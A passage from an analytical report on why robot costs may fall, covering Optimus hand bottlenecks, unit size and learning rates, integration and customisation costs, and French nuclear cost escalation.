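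Companies that make their own parts can also try more designs. Unitree makes its own motors and gears and can turn a new joint design into a sample within weeks, while a Western company that relies on outside suppliers may need more than three months. In the McNerney model, faster testing moves a company along its cost curve faster without making the curve steeper. Four times as many attempts would cut cost by 37% if γd* is 3, but by only 13% if it is 10.

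Companies learn less from each other's production when their designs have little in common. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, warns that building one variant may do little to lower the cost of another if their materials, designs and suppliers differ. China has about 200 humanoid companies. If each held an equal share of total production and learned nothing from the rest, it would be nearly eight doublings of production behind an industry that shared all its experience. The real gap is smaller because many of these companies use motors, sensors and batteries that suppliers had already developed for drones and electric cars, and standard joints would narrow it further.

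### The hand problem

A dexterous hand does worst on Schmidt's test because its motors, gears, wiring and sensors have to fit into a space the size of a human hand. A stronger finger motor takes up room that another part needs and puts more force on the gears. Thicker skin lasts longer but changes what the sensors beneath it can feel. The hand's weight also matters most when the arm is stretched out. The G1 can hold 5 kilograms in that position for only about a minute, so adding a kilogram to the hand would use up a fifth of that load.

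Tesla's experience with its Optimus humanoid suggests that the hand is a bottleneck in practice. On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, chief executive Elon Musk agreed that the hand was the main hardware issue (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they don't heal. An Optimus engineer said the custom gears also raised reliability concerns. Musk wanted to be sure the robot would not wear out after a month, and expected deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027.

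Tesla has installed most of a production line for a million robots a year. Musk expected it to take at least another year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, because parts of the design were still changing. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that most of the electrical and mechanical design was settling down and the hand was the hardest part left. The model predicts that a bottleneck will lag like this, but the hand may be lagging because its parts are so interdependent (a high d*) or because durable small gears and soft skin are hard to make at all (a high γ). Modularity would help only with the interdependence.

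Tesla has also had problems producing its Optimus robots. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes a September report by the news site The Information, which described fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that could not maintain quality at volume. Tesla was making several hundred robots a week by August, mostly for its own testing and data collection. The version it plans to sell still had to meet stricter durability standards.

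Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said that the weakest link in the supply chain would determine output. The number of parts greatly affects output, even though it does not affect the long-run learning rate. If each part independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being defective, about 63% of robots would contain at least one defective part. At 1 in 100,000, about 10% would. In December, Musk called manufacturing robots at scale at least ten times as hard as designing them, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

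Short-lived hands would raise the cost of an hour's work even if the rest of the robot were cheap. If a pair costs $3,000 and the robot works 2,000 useful hours a year, replacing the hands every year adds $1.50 to the cost of each hour, while replacing them every month adds $18.

Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that workers can swap quickly, instead of building touch sensors into the Optimus robot's hand, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*. Tesla could then replace a worn glove without replacing the hand. If the connection between glove and hand stayed the same, it could also improve the sensors without redesigning the fingers. The gears and motors inside the hand would still wear out.

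Some jobs don't need fingers. In the warehouse work that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe, humanoids move bins of 2 to 4 kilograms from mobile robots to conveyor belts, which takes little dexterity. Arms and wheeled robots with simple grippers can do other work of this kind, so the cost of these robots could keep falling even if dexterous hands remain expensive.

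## Unit size and repetition

A humanoid robot has a complicated design, but it is small, and a factory can make thousands of identical copies. There is reason to expect such units to get cheaper faster than large ones.

### Why size might matter

A power company can add a gigawatt of capacity with one large reactor or with 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts each. The reactor's builders get to practise once, while the panel makers double their cumulative production about 21 times. Even at a learning rate of 10%, the last panel would cost 11% as much as the first.

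Reaching a given capacity takes more small units than large ones, which gives small units a head start but not a higher learning rate. Doubling total capacity doubles the number of units whatever their size, so if only repetition mattered, reactors and panels could have the same learning rate.

Faster redesign could raise the rate itself. If a plant takes seven years to build and engineers wait until it is finished before changing the design, they get three generations in 21 years, while a manufacturer that releases a new model every year gets 21. Failures are cheaper too, since ten bad prototypes at $30,000 each waste $300,000, while a failed power plant can waste billions. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, argue that makers of small mass-produced units can introduce improvements more easily and scrap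 poor designs earlier.

Large units benefit from economies of scale within the unit. Doubling every dimension of a tank takes about four times as much wall but gives eight times the volume. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) cites figures that attribute almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970 to larger plants. Makers of small units can get economies of scale from the factory instead. Bigger factories account for over a third of the fall in solar module costs from 2001 to 2012.

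Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013), in *Small Modular Infrastructure*, found that learning from mass production generally saves as much capital cost as building bigger units does. Builders can also repeat a large design, as South Korea and China did to cut the cost of large reactors, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Robot makers have less choice, because a robot twice the size of a person would be useless for most jobs. They have to rely on experience and larger factories.

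### Evidence from energy technologies

In the journal *Science*, Wilson and colleagues compared the unit sizes and learning rates of energy technologies, from household devices to power plants. They calculated the learning rate in two ways. The conventional rate is based on cumulative capacity, so it includes savings from building larger units as well as savings from experience. If doubling the size of each plant cuts the cost per megawatt by 15%, the conventional rate includes that saving even if the builders learned nothing. The second rate is based on the number of units built instead of megawatts, and it excludes the savings from larger units.

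Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates on both measures. In each case, unit size accounted for about a third of the variation between technologies (R² of about 0.33). The link therefore doesn't depend on how the calculation treats growth in unit size. The second result is less certain, because its significance level implies a sample of about 15 technologies, compared with about 31 for the first.

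Sweerts and colleagues collected published learning rates for 41 energy technologies and found a weaker link between unit size and learning rate, with an R² of 0.22. Each tenfold reduction in unit size went with a learning rate about 1.5 percentage points higher. Their trend line gives rates above 17% for units smaller than 10 kilowatts and below 11% for units larger than 100 megawatts. After 20 doublings, a technology with an 11% learning rate would cost four times as much as one that started at the same cost and had a 17% rate.

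Most robots use less than 10 kilowatts, so the trend suggests a learning rate of about 18%. But the 41 technologies are so scattered around the trend line that a rough 95% range for a new technology runs from about 1% to 35%. Knowing that a robot is small therefore raises the best estimate of its learning rate only slightly.

Some of the apparent benefit of small size may come from simplicity, because the cheaper units in Wilson and colleagues' data also have far fewer parts (R² of 0.77). A humanoid is small but complex, and Tesla's Optimus has 10,000 parts. Wilson and colleagues also warn that their comparisons leave out many other variables, such as how profitable a technology is for its buyers.

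The sample of Sweerts and colleagues has a similar problem. Products that use energy, such as home appliances and vehicles, have an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 10% for technologies that supply it. The supply technologies are mostly larger, but they also differ in customers, regulation and the amount of on-site work. Sweerts and colleagues conclude that researchers must resolve such problems before they can reliably predict a learning rate from a technology's physical features.

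### Cost overruns

Building from small repeated units also seems to make costs easier to predict. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 types, measuring from the final decision to invest and excluding inflation. Solar farms went over budget by 1% on average, wind farms by 12%, mines by 27%, hydroelectric dams by 75% and nuclear plants by 120%. Only one of the 41 solar farms exceeded its budget by more than half, compared with 55% of the nuclear plants.

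Flyvbjerg and colleagues class solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines as "modular natives", meaning that builders assemble them from a repeated basic unit. These projects went over budget by 12% on average, against 54% for all other projects. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody has a good measure of modularity, so Flyvbjerg's team used their own judgement and gave the label to the four types with the smallest overruns. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and IT projects make up just over half of the rest. Without the IT projects, the average overrun for non-modular projects falls to about 33%. Roads, which don't have the label, went over budget by 15%, almost the same as pipelines at 14%.

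An overrun measures how far a project's cost exceeded its budget, not how costs change from one project to the next. Dams could get cheaper every decade and still cost 75% more than planned each time. So these figures are better evidence of the risk of investing in a large plant than of its learning rate. Investors also risk delays. Researchers at Boston University found that the average energy project takes almost two years longer than planned.

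### Why cars spread slowly

Technologies with small units also tend to spread faster, but the relationship is weak. Wilson and colleagues measured how long each technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market, and unit cost explained only 22% of the variation (R² of 0.22). Cars were the slowest, although a car is much smaller and cheaper than a power plant. Roads, fuel supply and people's habits had to change as cars spread.

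One part of this change was fast in the United States. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) reports that the country had four motor vehicles in 1895, 8,000 in 1900 and almost half a million in 1910. Cars outnumbered non-farm horses and mules by 1917 and had replaced nearly all of them by 1930. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) estimates that cars took about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of road vehicles.

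Those early cars did the work of horses on existing roads. Improving the roads took much longer. About 8% of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, half in the 1940s, and about 90% in the 1980s. Car ownership kept growing as roads and suburbs spread, from 23 million cars in 1930 to 125 million in 1983. Cars therefore spread quickly when measured by their share of vehicles on the road, but slowly when measured against the number that Americans eventually owned.

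Even the fast part took longer than some people in the industry expected. In 1900 the carmaker Albert Pope predicted that within ten years large American cities would have more cars than they had horses at the time, as Flink recounts in *Car Culture*. But in 1910 the whole country had fewer than half a million motor vehicles, compared with about 3.3 million non-farm horses and mules in 1905.

Grubler and colleagues found the same pattern in other transport technologies. A new machine that uses existing infrastructure takes about a decade to spread, upgrading the infrastructure takes up to three decades, and building a new system takes four or five. A humanoid that takes over a person's workstation and uses the same shelves and tools is like a car replacing a horse. A robot that needs a rebuilt warehouse, or a home with wider doors and fewer stairs, can't be used until the building is altered.

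These times vary. Grubler and colleagues report that new energy technologies have typically needed about 22 years of early development before their markets took off. Jet aircraft and nuclear power needed less, because around the Second World War military buyers wanted results and cared little about price. High profits also speed up adoption. In the economist Edwin Mansfield's sample of industrial innovations, doubling the initial cost slowed adoption as much as cutting profitability by a factor of 2.3. If advanced AI made robots much more profitable to use, they could spread faster than past machines of similar cost.

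### The large plants behind robots

A robot assembly plant is fairly easy to copy. The Chinese company UBTECH opened one in Liuzhou in September 2026 that can make 10,000 humanoids a year in 14,000 square metres, about two football pitches. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that a robot leaves the line every ten minutes, so making 10,000 takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. Running day and night, the same line could make about 50,000 a year if suppliers could deliver enough parts.

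The mines, power plants and chip plants that supply such a factory are much bigger. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, the average cost of a project ranges from $35 million to $19.5 billion depending on its type, and the average time from investment decision to opening ranges from one to 14 years. The costs and building times in the table below are only orders of magnitude, and the overruns come from Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

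| Plant | Cost | Building time | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, 100 megawatts | about $100 million | about a year | 1% |
| Gas or coal plant, 1 gigawatt | $1–3 billion | 3–5 years | 18% |
| Nuclear plant, 1 gigawatt | $3–15 billion | 5–15 years | 120% |
| Large mine | $0.5–5 billion | 2–5 years, often after a decade of exploration and permits | 27% |
| Advanced chip plant | $10–30 billion | 2–5 years | not covered |

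Which of these would limit robot production depends on how much each robot needs and how much the world already makes. Magnets are a common worry. A humanoid has more than 40 motors, which contain 2 to 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* estimates that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's yearly magnet output. The next table scales that estimate down and assumes each robot draws 500 watts on average.

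| Humanoids made per year | Factories like UBTECH's | Share of present magnet output | Power for one year's robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 2% | 0.5 gigawatts |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 19% | 5 gigawatts |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 186% | 50 gigawatts |

At a million robots a year, none of the large plants is likely to be the main limit. Gears, hands and other specialised parts would probably run short first. At 10 million, robot makers would need about a fifth of the world's current magnet output. They could probably get it by outbidding other buyers, since the magnets in a humanoid cost a few hundred dollars at most. At 100 million, robots alone would need almost twice what the world now produces, so new mines and refineries would have to open.

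The chips inside the robots look less likely to limit production. If a large plant processes 50,000 silicon wafers a month and each wafer holds the processors for 50 robots, that plant can supply processors for 30 million robots a year. Chips would be a tighter limit if the AI that operates the robots ran in data centres, which need many more of them. Electricity is also unlikely to be the first limit, because solar farms are quick to build and seldom go far over budget, though running robots at night would also require grid batteries or other power plants.

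Mines are harder to speed up. If robot output doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in the five years it might take to build a mine. Investors would have to approve the mine when robot makers were buying only about 3% of the magnets they would need by the time it opened. Fast growth would still be possible, but investors would have to bet on it well in advance.

Designers can also reduce the need for magnets. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* projects that production of industrial robots will grow by 15% in 2026 but magnet use in them by only 9%, partly because manufacturers are putting less magnet material in each robot. Adamas Intelligence notes that some motors need no rare-earth magnets, although switching to them would increase demand for other materials such as copper.

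The supporting plants might become smaller. Dahlgren and colleagues argue that large plants have an operating advantage mainly because they need fewer workers per unit of output, and that cheap automation can remove this advantage. Robots could then make it practical to refine metals in many small, identical plants, which would be faster to build and improve. This would not work everywhere, because Wilson and colleagues found no small-scale substitute for steel or cement production, and a mine has to be where the ore is.

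## Customisation and the cost of installing robots

A factory can make thousands of identical robots, but the sites where they will work all differ, so someone has to adapt either the robot or the site. The cost of that work may not fall as fast as the cost of the machine.

Abhishek Malhotra told Roberts that he had come across a similar problem in rural electrification. Solar lanterns, which combine a panel and an LED in one mass-produced product, became common in sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Asia. Mini-grids, which use solar panels and batteries to power a group of households, were often the cheapest option in theory, but they spread less easily than the small standard systems.

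### The Malhotra and Schmidt typology

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt reviewed published learning rates and sorted technologies by design complexity and need for customisation. The review covered 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

Each measure has three levels. A design can be simple, design-intensive or complex, and a product can be standardised, mass-customised or customised. A mass-customised product has a standard core that needs some adjustment for each site. Rooftop solar is mass-customised because the mounting has to suit the roof. Insulating an existing building is fully customised because the work depends on the building, the climate and the owner's preferences.

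Three levels of each measure give nine combinations, which Malhotra and Schmidt group into three types:

| Type | Design and customisation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar modules, LED lamps |
| 2 | Design-intensive, mass-customised or both | Wind turbines, cars, rooftop solar systems |
| 3 | Complex, customised or both | Nuclear plants, carbon capture, biomass power, building insulation |

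IISD's *Why the Cost of Carbon Capture and Storage Remains Persistently High*, which draws on the same review, gives a median learning rate of 23% for solar modules and a range of 2% to 7% for carbon capture on gas power plants. Schmidt told Roberts that the typology probably could not separate a technology with a learning rate of 12% from one with 15%, but could separate 10% or 12% from 20% or 25%, a gap that makes a large difference to cost after ten doublings.

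Customisation slows learning because experience from one site may not apply at the next. A crew that has learned to run a biomass plant on rice husks has to relearn part of the job when the fuel changes to wood chips. IIT Delhi notes that much of the knowledge behind a customised technology can quickly become obsolete in a new setting.

The typology has a serious weakness, which its developers acknowledge. Placing a technology on the grid still takes judgement, and anyone who places solar panels or nuclear plants already knows how their costs turned out. Researchers have several ways to measure complexity and customisation, but Malhotra and Schmidt call for work on characterising technologies in a "systematic and replicable manner". They were trying to measure complexity from the text of patents. For customisation, Malhotra suggested measuring how much the designs on the market vary, but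 said this needed much more work.

The grid also can't isolate the effect of customisation. Carbon capture plants are customised, but they are also complex, large and few in number, and any of these could explain their low learning rates.

A technology can move on the grid as its makers standardise it. Early wind turbines had many designs to suit local winds. Manufacturers later settled on common platforms and adapted details, such as blade coatings for cold or desert climates. Malhotra warned against forcing standardisation. Some people in India want a standard battery that drivers can swap between scooters of any make, but he thought it was too early to know which design was best.

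On this grid, an industrial robot arm belongs near cars, but its installation often belongs with building insulation, because engineers plan each installation for a particular site. Schmidt criticised forecasters who had applied solar's learning rate to machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, since nobody will mass-produce those machines as small units. The same objection applies to a forecast that uses one solar-like rate for both a robot and its installation.

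### Why solar installation got cheaper

Solar power provides the best evidence on how installation costs fall. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, separated improvements in equipment from improvements in soft technology, their term for the services and processes needed to put a system in place, including how long design, installation and permitting take and what the workers earn.

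Earlier studies usually divided costs into hardware and "soft costs", such as installation, and tracked how each changed. Klemun's team also asked what had caused each change. If panels become more efficient, for example, a crew has fewer of them to mount for the same output, so better hardware lowers the cost of installation.

A solar system in 2017 cost about 1% of what it did in 1980. Soft technology accounted for only 10% to 15% of that fall, according to *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition* (2023), an article from Klemun's university, HKUST. Better hardware produced nearly 80% of the decline even in deployment costs. Panel efficiency roughly doubled over the period, which alone cut system cost by 17%, and about 40% of that saving came through lower soft costs.

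Hardware improvements can make installation faster, as a lighter solar panel does, but improvements in soft technology, such as faster permitting, mostly leave the hardware unchanged. Hardware improvements also spread easily, because a factory builds them into a product and ships it around the world. Soft technology spreads less easily because it depends on people and institutions, which move less. Klemun and colleagues found that differences between countries in soft technology persisted and that soft costs grew as a share of the total.

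Baumgärtner and Farmer found that national balance-of-system costs move back towards the global level within about five to seven years, but those costs include equipment that countries can import, such as inverters and mounting frames. Klemun's team isolated the local processes, so the two studies measure different things and their findings don't necessarily conflict.

If robots follow the same pattern, most of the savings on installation will come from better robots, with less from integrators working faster. Collaborative robots, or cobots, already save money this way. They are arms designed to work safely near people, so they often don't need the cage that surrounds a conventional arm, which removes a cost from the site. The drawback of this design is that cobots can be too slow or too weak for some industrial jobs.

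A robot maker can copy a program that recognises parts or plans movements to every robot it sells, whereas a solar installer's skill stays with the installer. Such software spreads the way Klemun's team says hardware does, even though it replaces work that would count as soft technology. The history of solar may therefore understate how much of a robot's installation can improve as quickly as traded products do.

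Lower soft costs are not always better. Klemun points out in HKUST's article that a slower process can make a technology safer or suit its users better. A robot buyer who skips a week of testing saves money on installation but risks damaged goods or injuries later.

### Experience that stays local

A cost forecast also has to specify whether learning is global or local. With global learning, an installation anywhere lowers costs everywhere, while with local learning, a country's costs fall only as its own firms gain experience.

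Suppose setting up a robot costs $100,000, excluding the robot itself, and this cost has a learning rate of 10%. The cumulative number of installations then grows 16-fold worldwide but only doubles in one country. Set-up in that country will cost about $66,000 if learning is global, or $90,000 if it is local.

Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, explored this problem for equipment that splits water to make hydrogen. They divided a plant's cost into three parts:

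- the stack, a factory-made unit in which the water splits
- the supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks
- engineering, procurement and construction, which includes permits and work on site

Stacks come in two main designs, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). Atouife and Jenkins assumed a learning rate of 20% for stacks and 10% for everything else, and varied only the rules about who learns from whom. They chose these rates to illustrate the problem, so the results show how sensitive a forecast is to those rules and don't predict actual costs.

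Switching from global to local learning in the non-stack costs changed the 2030 cost forecast for the United States by about $215 per kilowatt. It made almost no difference in China, where those costs were already low. Under local learning, the United States would have to build about 54 gigawatts to bring its non-stack costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt, but it was forecast to build only 10 by 2030. Under global learning, the world would have to build about 189 gigawatts, but capacity built in any country would help lower American costs.

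Atouife and Jenkins also considered a mixed case in which the cost of supporting equipment falls with global experience and the cost of site work falls with local experience. This is probably the closest match for robots. A company can design a standard package with an arm, a gripper and a safety scanner and sell it worldwide, but fitting it into a particular production line remains local work. The more of an installation suppliers can put into the package, the more of it can benefit from experience elsewhere.

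Supply chains can also split by region. Atouife and Jenkins modelled separate Chinese and Western manufacturing, which might result from trade barriers or limits on selling factory equipment abroad. Their results could mislead forecasters. Cutting the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt took about $60 billion of spending on stacks when all stack makers learned together, but only about $3 billion when they learned separately.

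Splitting an industry doesn't really make progress 20 times cheaper, because the two models start from different installed bases. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost takes about three doublings of installed capacity in either model. The shared model starts from about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline, so three doublings require a huge amount of building. The separate model starts from about 1 gigawatt of PEM stacks, which the industry can double quickly. In the separate model, each region also pays for its own progress, so lowering costs everywhere takes more building in total than if the regions shared what they learned.

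A forecast that counts only American humanoids could be wrong in the same way. If their makers already benefit from a large Chinese parts industry, the robots' price already reflects some of the early savings in the forecast.

### The cost of a robot cell

An industrial robot usually works in a cell with other equipment, such as fixtures that hold parts in known positions.

For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. One large integrator, a firm that installs robots for other companies, told them that robots had become cheap but integration had not. Even after a small change to a production line, a manufacturer could have to call the integrator back to redesign the cell. Robots from different makers used different programming languages and connections, so skill with one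 brand didn't fully carry over to another. Large manufacturers also had to connect new robots to equipment that was 15 or 20 years old.

Brown's *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots* reports that Julie Shah later put the cost of integration at four to five times that of the robot. In Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman says that, as a rule of thumb, a complete package ready to produce parts costs four to six times the robot's price.

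In a trade estimate from LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration*, the arm and its controller account for 30% to 40% of the cost of a typical cell, the gripper and tooling for 10% to 20%, fixtures for 10% to 15%, and safety equipment for 8% to 12%. The midpoints of these ranges leave a little over a quarter for everything else, such as programming, engineering and testing.

The next table converts these estimates to a common measure and adds price ranges from Standard Bots, which sells robots and so has an interest in making them look affordable.

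| Source | Kind of robot | Installed cost ÷ robot price |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | Industrial robot | 3–5 |
| Brown, citing Shah | Industrial and collaborative robots | 5–6 |
| Inbolt, citing Yaskawa Motoman | Industrial arm | 4–6 |
| LANPDT | Industrial arm | 2.5–3.3 |
| Standard Bots | Industrial arm | 2.5–3 |
| Standard Bots | Collaborative arm | 1.6–2 |
| Standard Bots | Mobile robot for warehouses | 1.3–2 |

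The estimates differ partly because they cover different work. An arm that loads one machine needs far less engineering than a group of arms that weld a car body together. The ratio of installed cost to robot price also rises when robots get cheaper and integration doesn't. If a robot costs $50,000 and its integration $100,000, the installed cost is three times the robot's price. If the robot's price falls to $25,000 and integration stays the same, the ratio rises to five, although the buyer pays less. The higher ratios from Shah and Yaskawa Motoman therefore don't show that integration has become more expensive since Evans wrote in 2000.

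There are some signs that installation has become simpler since 2020. Rocking Robots, a trade publication, describes a study of Danish automation products for Czech factories. Danish companies sell ready-made systems that local integrators can set up without much custom programming, and an adviser on the study said this reduced cost and delivery time. But the study aimed to find export opportunities for Danish companies, and the claim comes without a before-and-after comparison.

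The market in that study is also small. The Embassy of Denmark in the Czech Republic puts it at €31 million to €55 million over three to five years, not counting integration, and identifies 6,764 small and medium-sized companies as the main targets. That averages €4,600 to €8,100 per company, less than the price of most new robot arms, so the estimate implies that most of these companies will not buy one. None of these sources follows the same kind of installation over time, so it remains uncertain whether integration has become cheaper.

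### Moving customisation into software

Supporters of general-purpose robots think most of this work can disappear. Conventional arms need fixtures and engineers because they can't see or reason. A robot with good vision, adaptable hands and capable software could pick parts out of a bin, use tools made for people, and learn a new job from a spoken request or a demonstration. The maker would sell one standard machine, and software would adapt it to each job, much as millions of people run different apps on the same model of phone.

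On Malhotra and Schmidt's grid, this would move the installed robot from customised to mass-customised, or even standardised. It might also make the machine more complex, because a robot that can do many jobs needs more joints, sensors and computing power than a single-purpose one. A general-purpose robot is therefore unlikely to become as simple as a solar module, and at best would join cars and wind turbines in the middle group.

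Using the middle of each range in LANPDT's breakdown, a $200,000 cell includes $70,000 for the arm, $30,000 for tooling, $25,000 for fixtures, $20,000 for safety equipment and $55,000 for everything else. Software that eliminated all of that last item, including the programming, would cut the total by about 28%. If better vision also made the fixtures unnecessary, the saving would reach 40%. Further savings would require a hand that could replace special tools and a body safe enough to work without guards. These hardware improvements might raise the price of the robot.

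Customised software also costs money. If training a robot for a new skill costs $1 million, the cost per robot is $100 when 10,000 robots use the skill and $100,000 when only ten do. Common tasks would therefore become cheap to automate first, while rare tasks would stay expensive unless a robot could learn them from a few examples.

### A warehouse, a machine shop and a home

The benefit of cheaper customisation depends on how long each set-up stays useful. The set-up cost per hour is the cost of the set-up divided by the hours of work that follow. The table below uses illustrative round numbers.

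| Case | Cost of one set-up | Hours of work it serves | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car plant, one robot for seven years | $150,000 | 28,000 | $5.36 |
| Warehouse, 100 robots for five years | $500,000 | 2,000,000 | $0.25 |
| Warehouse, five robots for five years | $500,000 | 100,000 | $5.00 |
| Machine shop, engineer sets up each job | $2,000 | 100 | $20.00 |
| Machine shop, worker teaches each job | $160 | 100 | $1.60 |
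| Machine shop, worker teaches a very short job | $160 | 5 | $32.00 |
| Home, one visit for five years | $500 | 3,650 | $0.14 |
| Home, one visit a month | $500 | 60 | $8.33 |

A large warehouse has little difficulty with customisation, because the cost of mapping the building and connecting to its stock-control software is spread across many robots doing the same job. A company with several similar warehouses can reuse most of the work. The owner can also rearrange the building to suit simple robots. Sanneman and colleagues call this a top-down approach, in which a company fits its tasks to the automation it already has. They consider it outdated in factories, but it can be cheap where the owner controls the layout and the work rarely changes. This weakens the case for general-purpose robots, because specialised ones may do the job for less. A small or crowded warehouse that can't rebuild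 its shelves would gain more from a robot that can use the existing ones.

General-purpose robots could make the most difference in small machine shops, which make many different parts in small batches. Sanneman and colleagues found that such companies often couldn't justify integration costs for short production runs. The American standards agency NIST (2021) published guidance to help small manufacturers work out the requirements of their own cells before adding a cobot. A large company can spread the work of defining requirements over many robots.

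Shah proposes letting the shop's own workers teach the robot, because they understand the job and outside programmers often don't. In the table, four hours of a worker's time at $40 an hour replaces $2,000 of engineering and cuts the cost per hour from $20 to $1.60. A robot with hands could also press the buttons on an old lathe, so the two wouldn't need to be connected electronically. But if a job takes only five hours, the worker might as well do it instead of spending four hours teaching the robot.

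Some physical customisation would remain in the shop. A lathe still has to clamp each part firmly, however well the robot can see. LANPDT advises manufacturers to add features such as a flat gripping surface to their products, which can make whole fixtures unnecessary. A shop that makes parts to its customers' drawings usually can't add such features.

A private home has no engineer, and its contents move around every day. An initial $500 set-up visit adds only 14 cents an hour if the robot works two hours a day for five years. But if a technician had to come every month at the same price because the family had moved the furniture or bought a new dishwasher, each hour of work would cost $8.33 more. A household can't share a technician among 100 robots as a warehouse can, so a home robot would have to adapt by itself or get help remotely.

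If home robots needed professional installation, the cost could stay high in some countries, as it has for rooftop solar. The panels are much the same everywhere, yet Atouife and Jenkins note that soft costs (those other than hardware) for home systems remain significantly higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. Owners can set up robot vacuum cleaners themselves because the machines do one fairly easy task and a missed patch of floor does no harm. A robot that cooks or lifts a frail person out of bed would have to be much more reliable.

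### Differences between sites that software can't remove

Sceptics reply that copying software can give a robot a skill but not the facts about a particular workplace. A robot may be able to stack boxes, but someone still has to tell it which boxes are fragile, which customer wants labels facing outwards, and what to do when the conveyor stops. Experienced workers often know these things without having written them down. Sanneman and colleagues found that projects went better when companies involved such workers in redesigning the production line.

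This objection is weaker against a capable robot, which could ask questions and learn from corrections. New employees also have to learn local information. If training a robot took a week of a colleague's time, as it might for a person, many employers would accept that. They would gain if the robot then passed what it had learned to every other robot on the site.

Responsibility for errors is harder to move into software. When an integrator builds a cell for one task, it can test that task and promise a specific result. The maker of a general-purpose robot can't test every job its customers might want done. Apart from any legal safety approval, each buyer has to decide how many errors are acceptable. If a robot makes one mistake in every 1,000 tasks, errors cost half a cent per task when each mistake damages a $5 box, but $2 per task when each one ruins a $2,000 machined part.

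Testing to a high standard takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a buyer needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. At one task a minute, that takes 50 hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 such trials, or 500 hours. A warehouse company can run such a test once and rely on the result at similar sites, at least until the software changes. A machine shop whose jobs last 100 hours can't spend 500 hours testing each one, so a person there would still have to inspect the parts.

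## Why some technologies become more expensive, and the part regulation plays

Customisation can make costs fall more slowly, but it doesn't explain why nuclear plants became more expensive as builders gained experience. Costs rose even in France, where conditions for learning were unusually good.

### The French reactors

France built 58 pressurised water reactors between 1971 and 1999. Under stable rules, the state-owned utility EDF ordered them in large batches, managed construction itself and changed the design only between batches. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), Arnulf Grubler calls the programme the most successful expansion of a complex, capital-intensive technology in the recent history of industrialised countries. Yet he found that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. In the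 journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), he calls this rise in costs "negative learning by doing".

Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he estimated them by dividing each year's total construction spending among the reactors under construction, using assumptions about how spending spreads over a project. In 1998 francs, the estimated cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors. Under other assumptions, the cost rose by a factor of between 3 and 4.2. The average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last.

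Grubler mainly blames the design changes. EDF moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones to save money, but the larger sites were more complex and took longer to build. French companies also replaced parts of the American design that EDF had started with, and the last four reactors used a new French design to which little earlier experience applied. He thinks better safety features added little to the cost, because they were never the main reason for the changes. This is a weak argument, since a redesign for other reasons can still include expensive safety features.

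*Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used figures for actual construction spending that the French state auditors published in 2012, and put the increase at only about 1.5 times. It found that building more reactors of the same type lowered costs, while larger reactors cost more per megawatt. Reactors that scored better on safety indicators were more expensive, contrary to Grubler's view.

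In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) say the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. Including these costs would raise the total by 14%, but would steepen the upward trend only if they fell mainly on the later reactors. The size of the French increase is therefore uncertain, but both sides agree that costs rose and that the move to larger reactors contributed.

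### South Korea and the wider record

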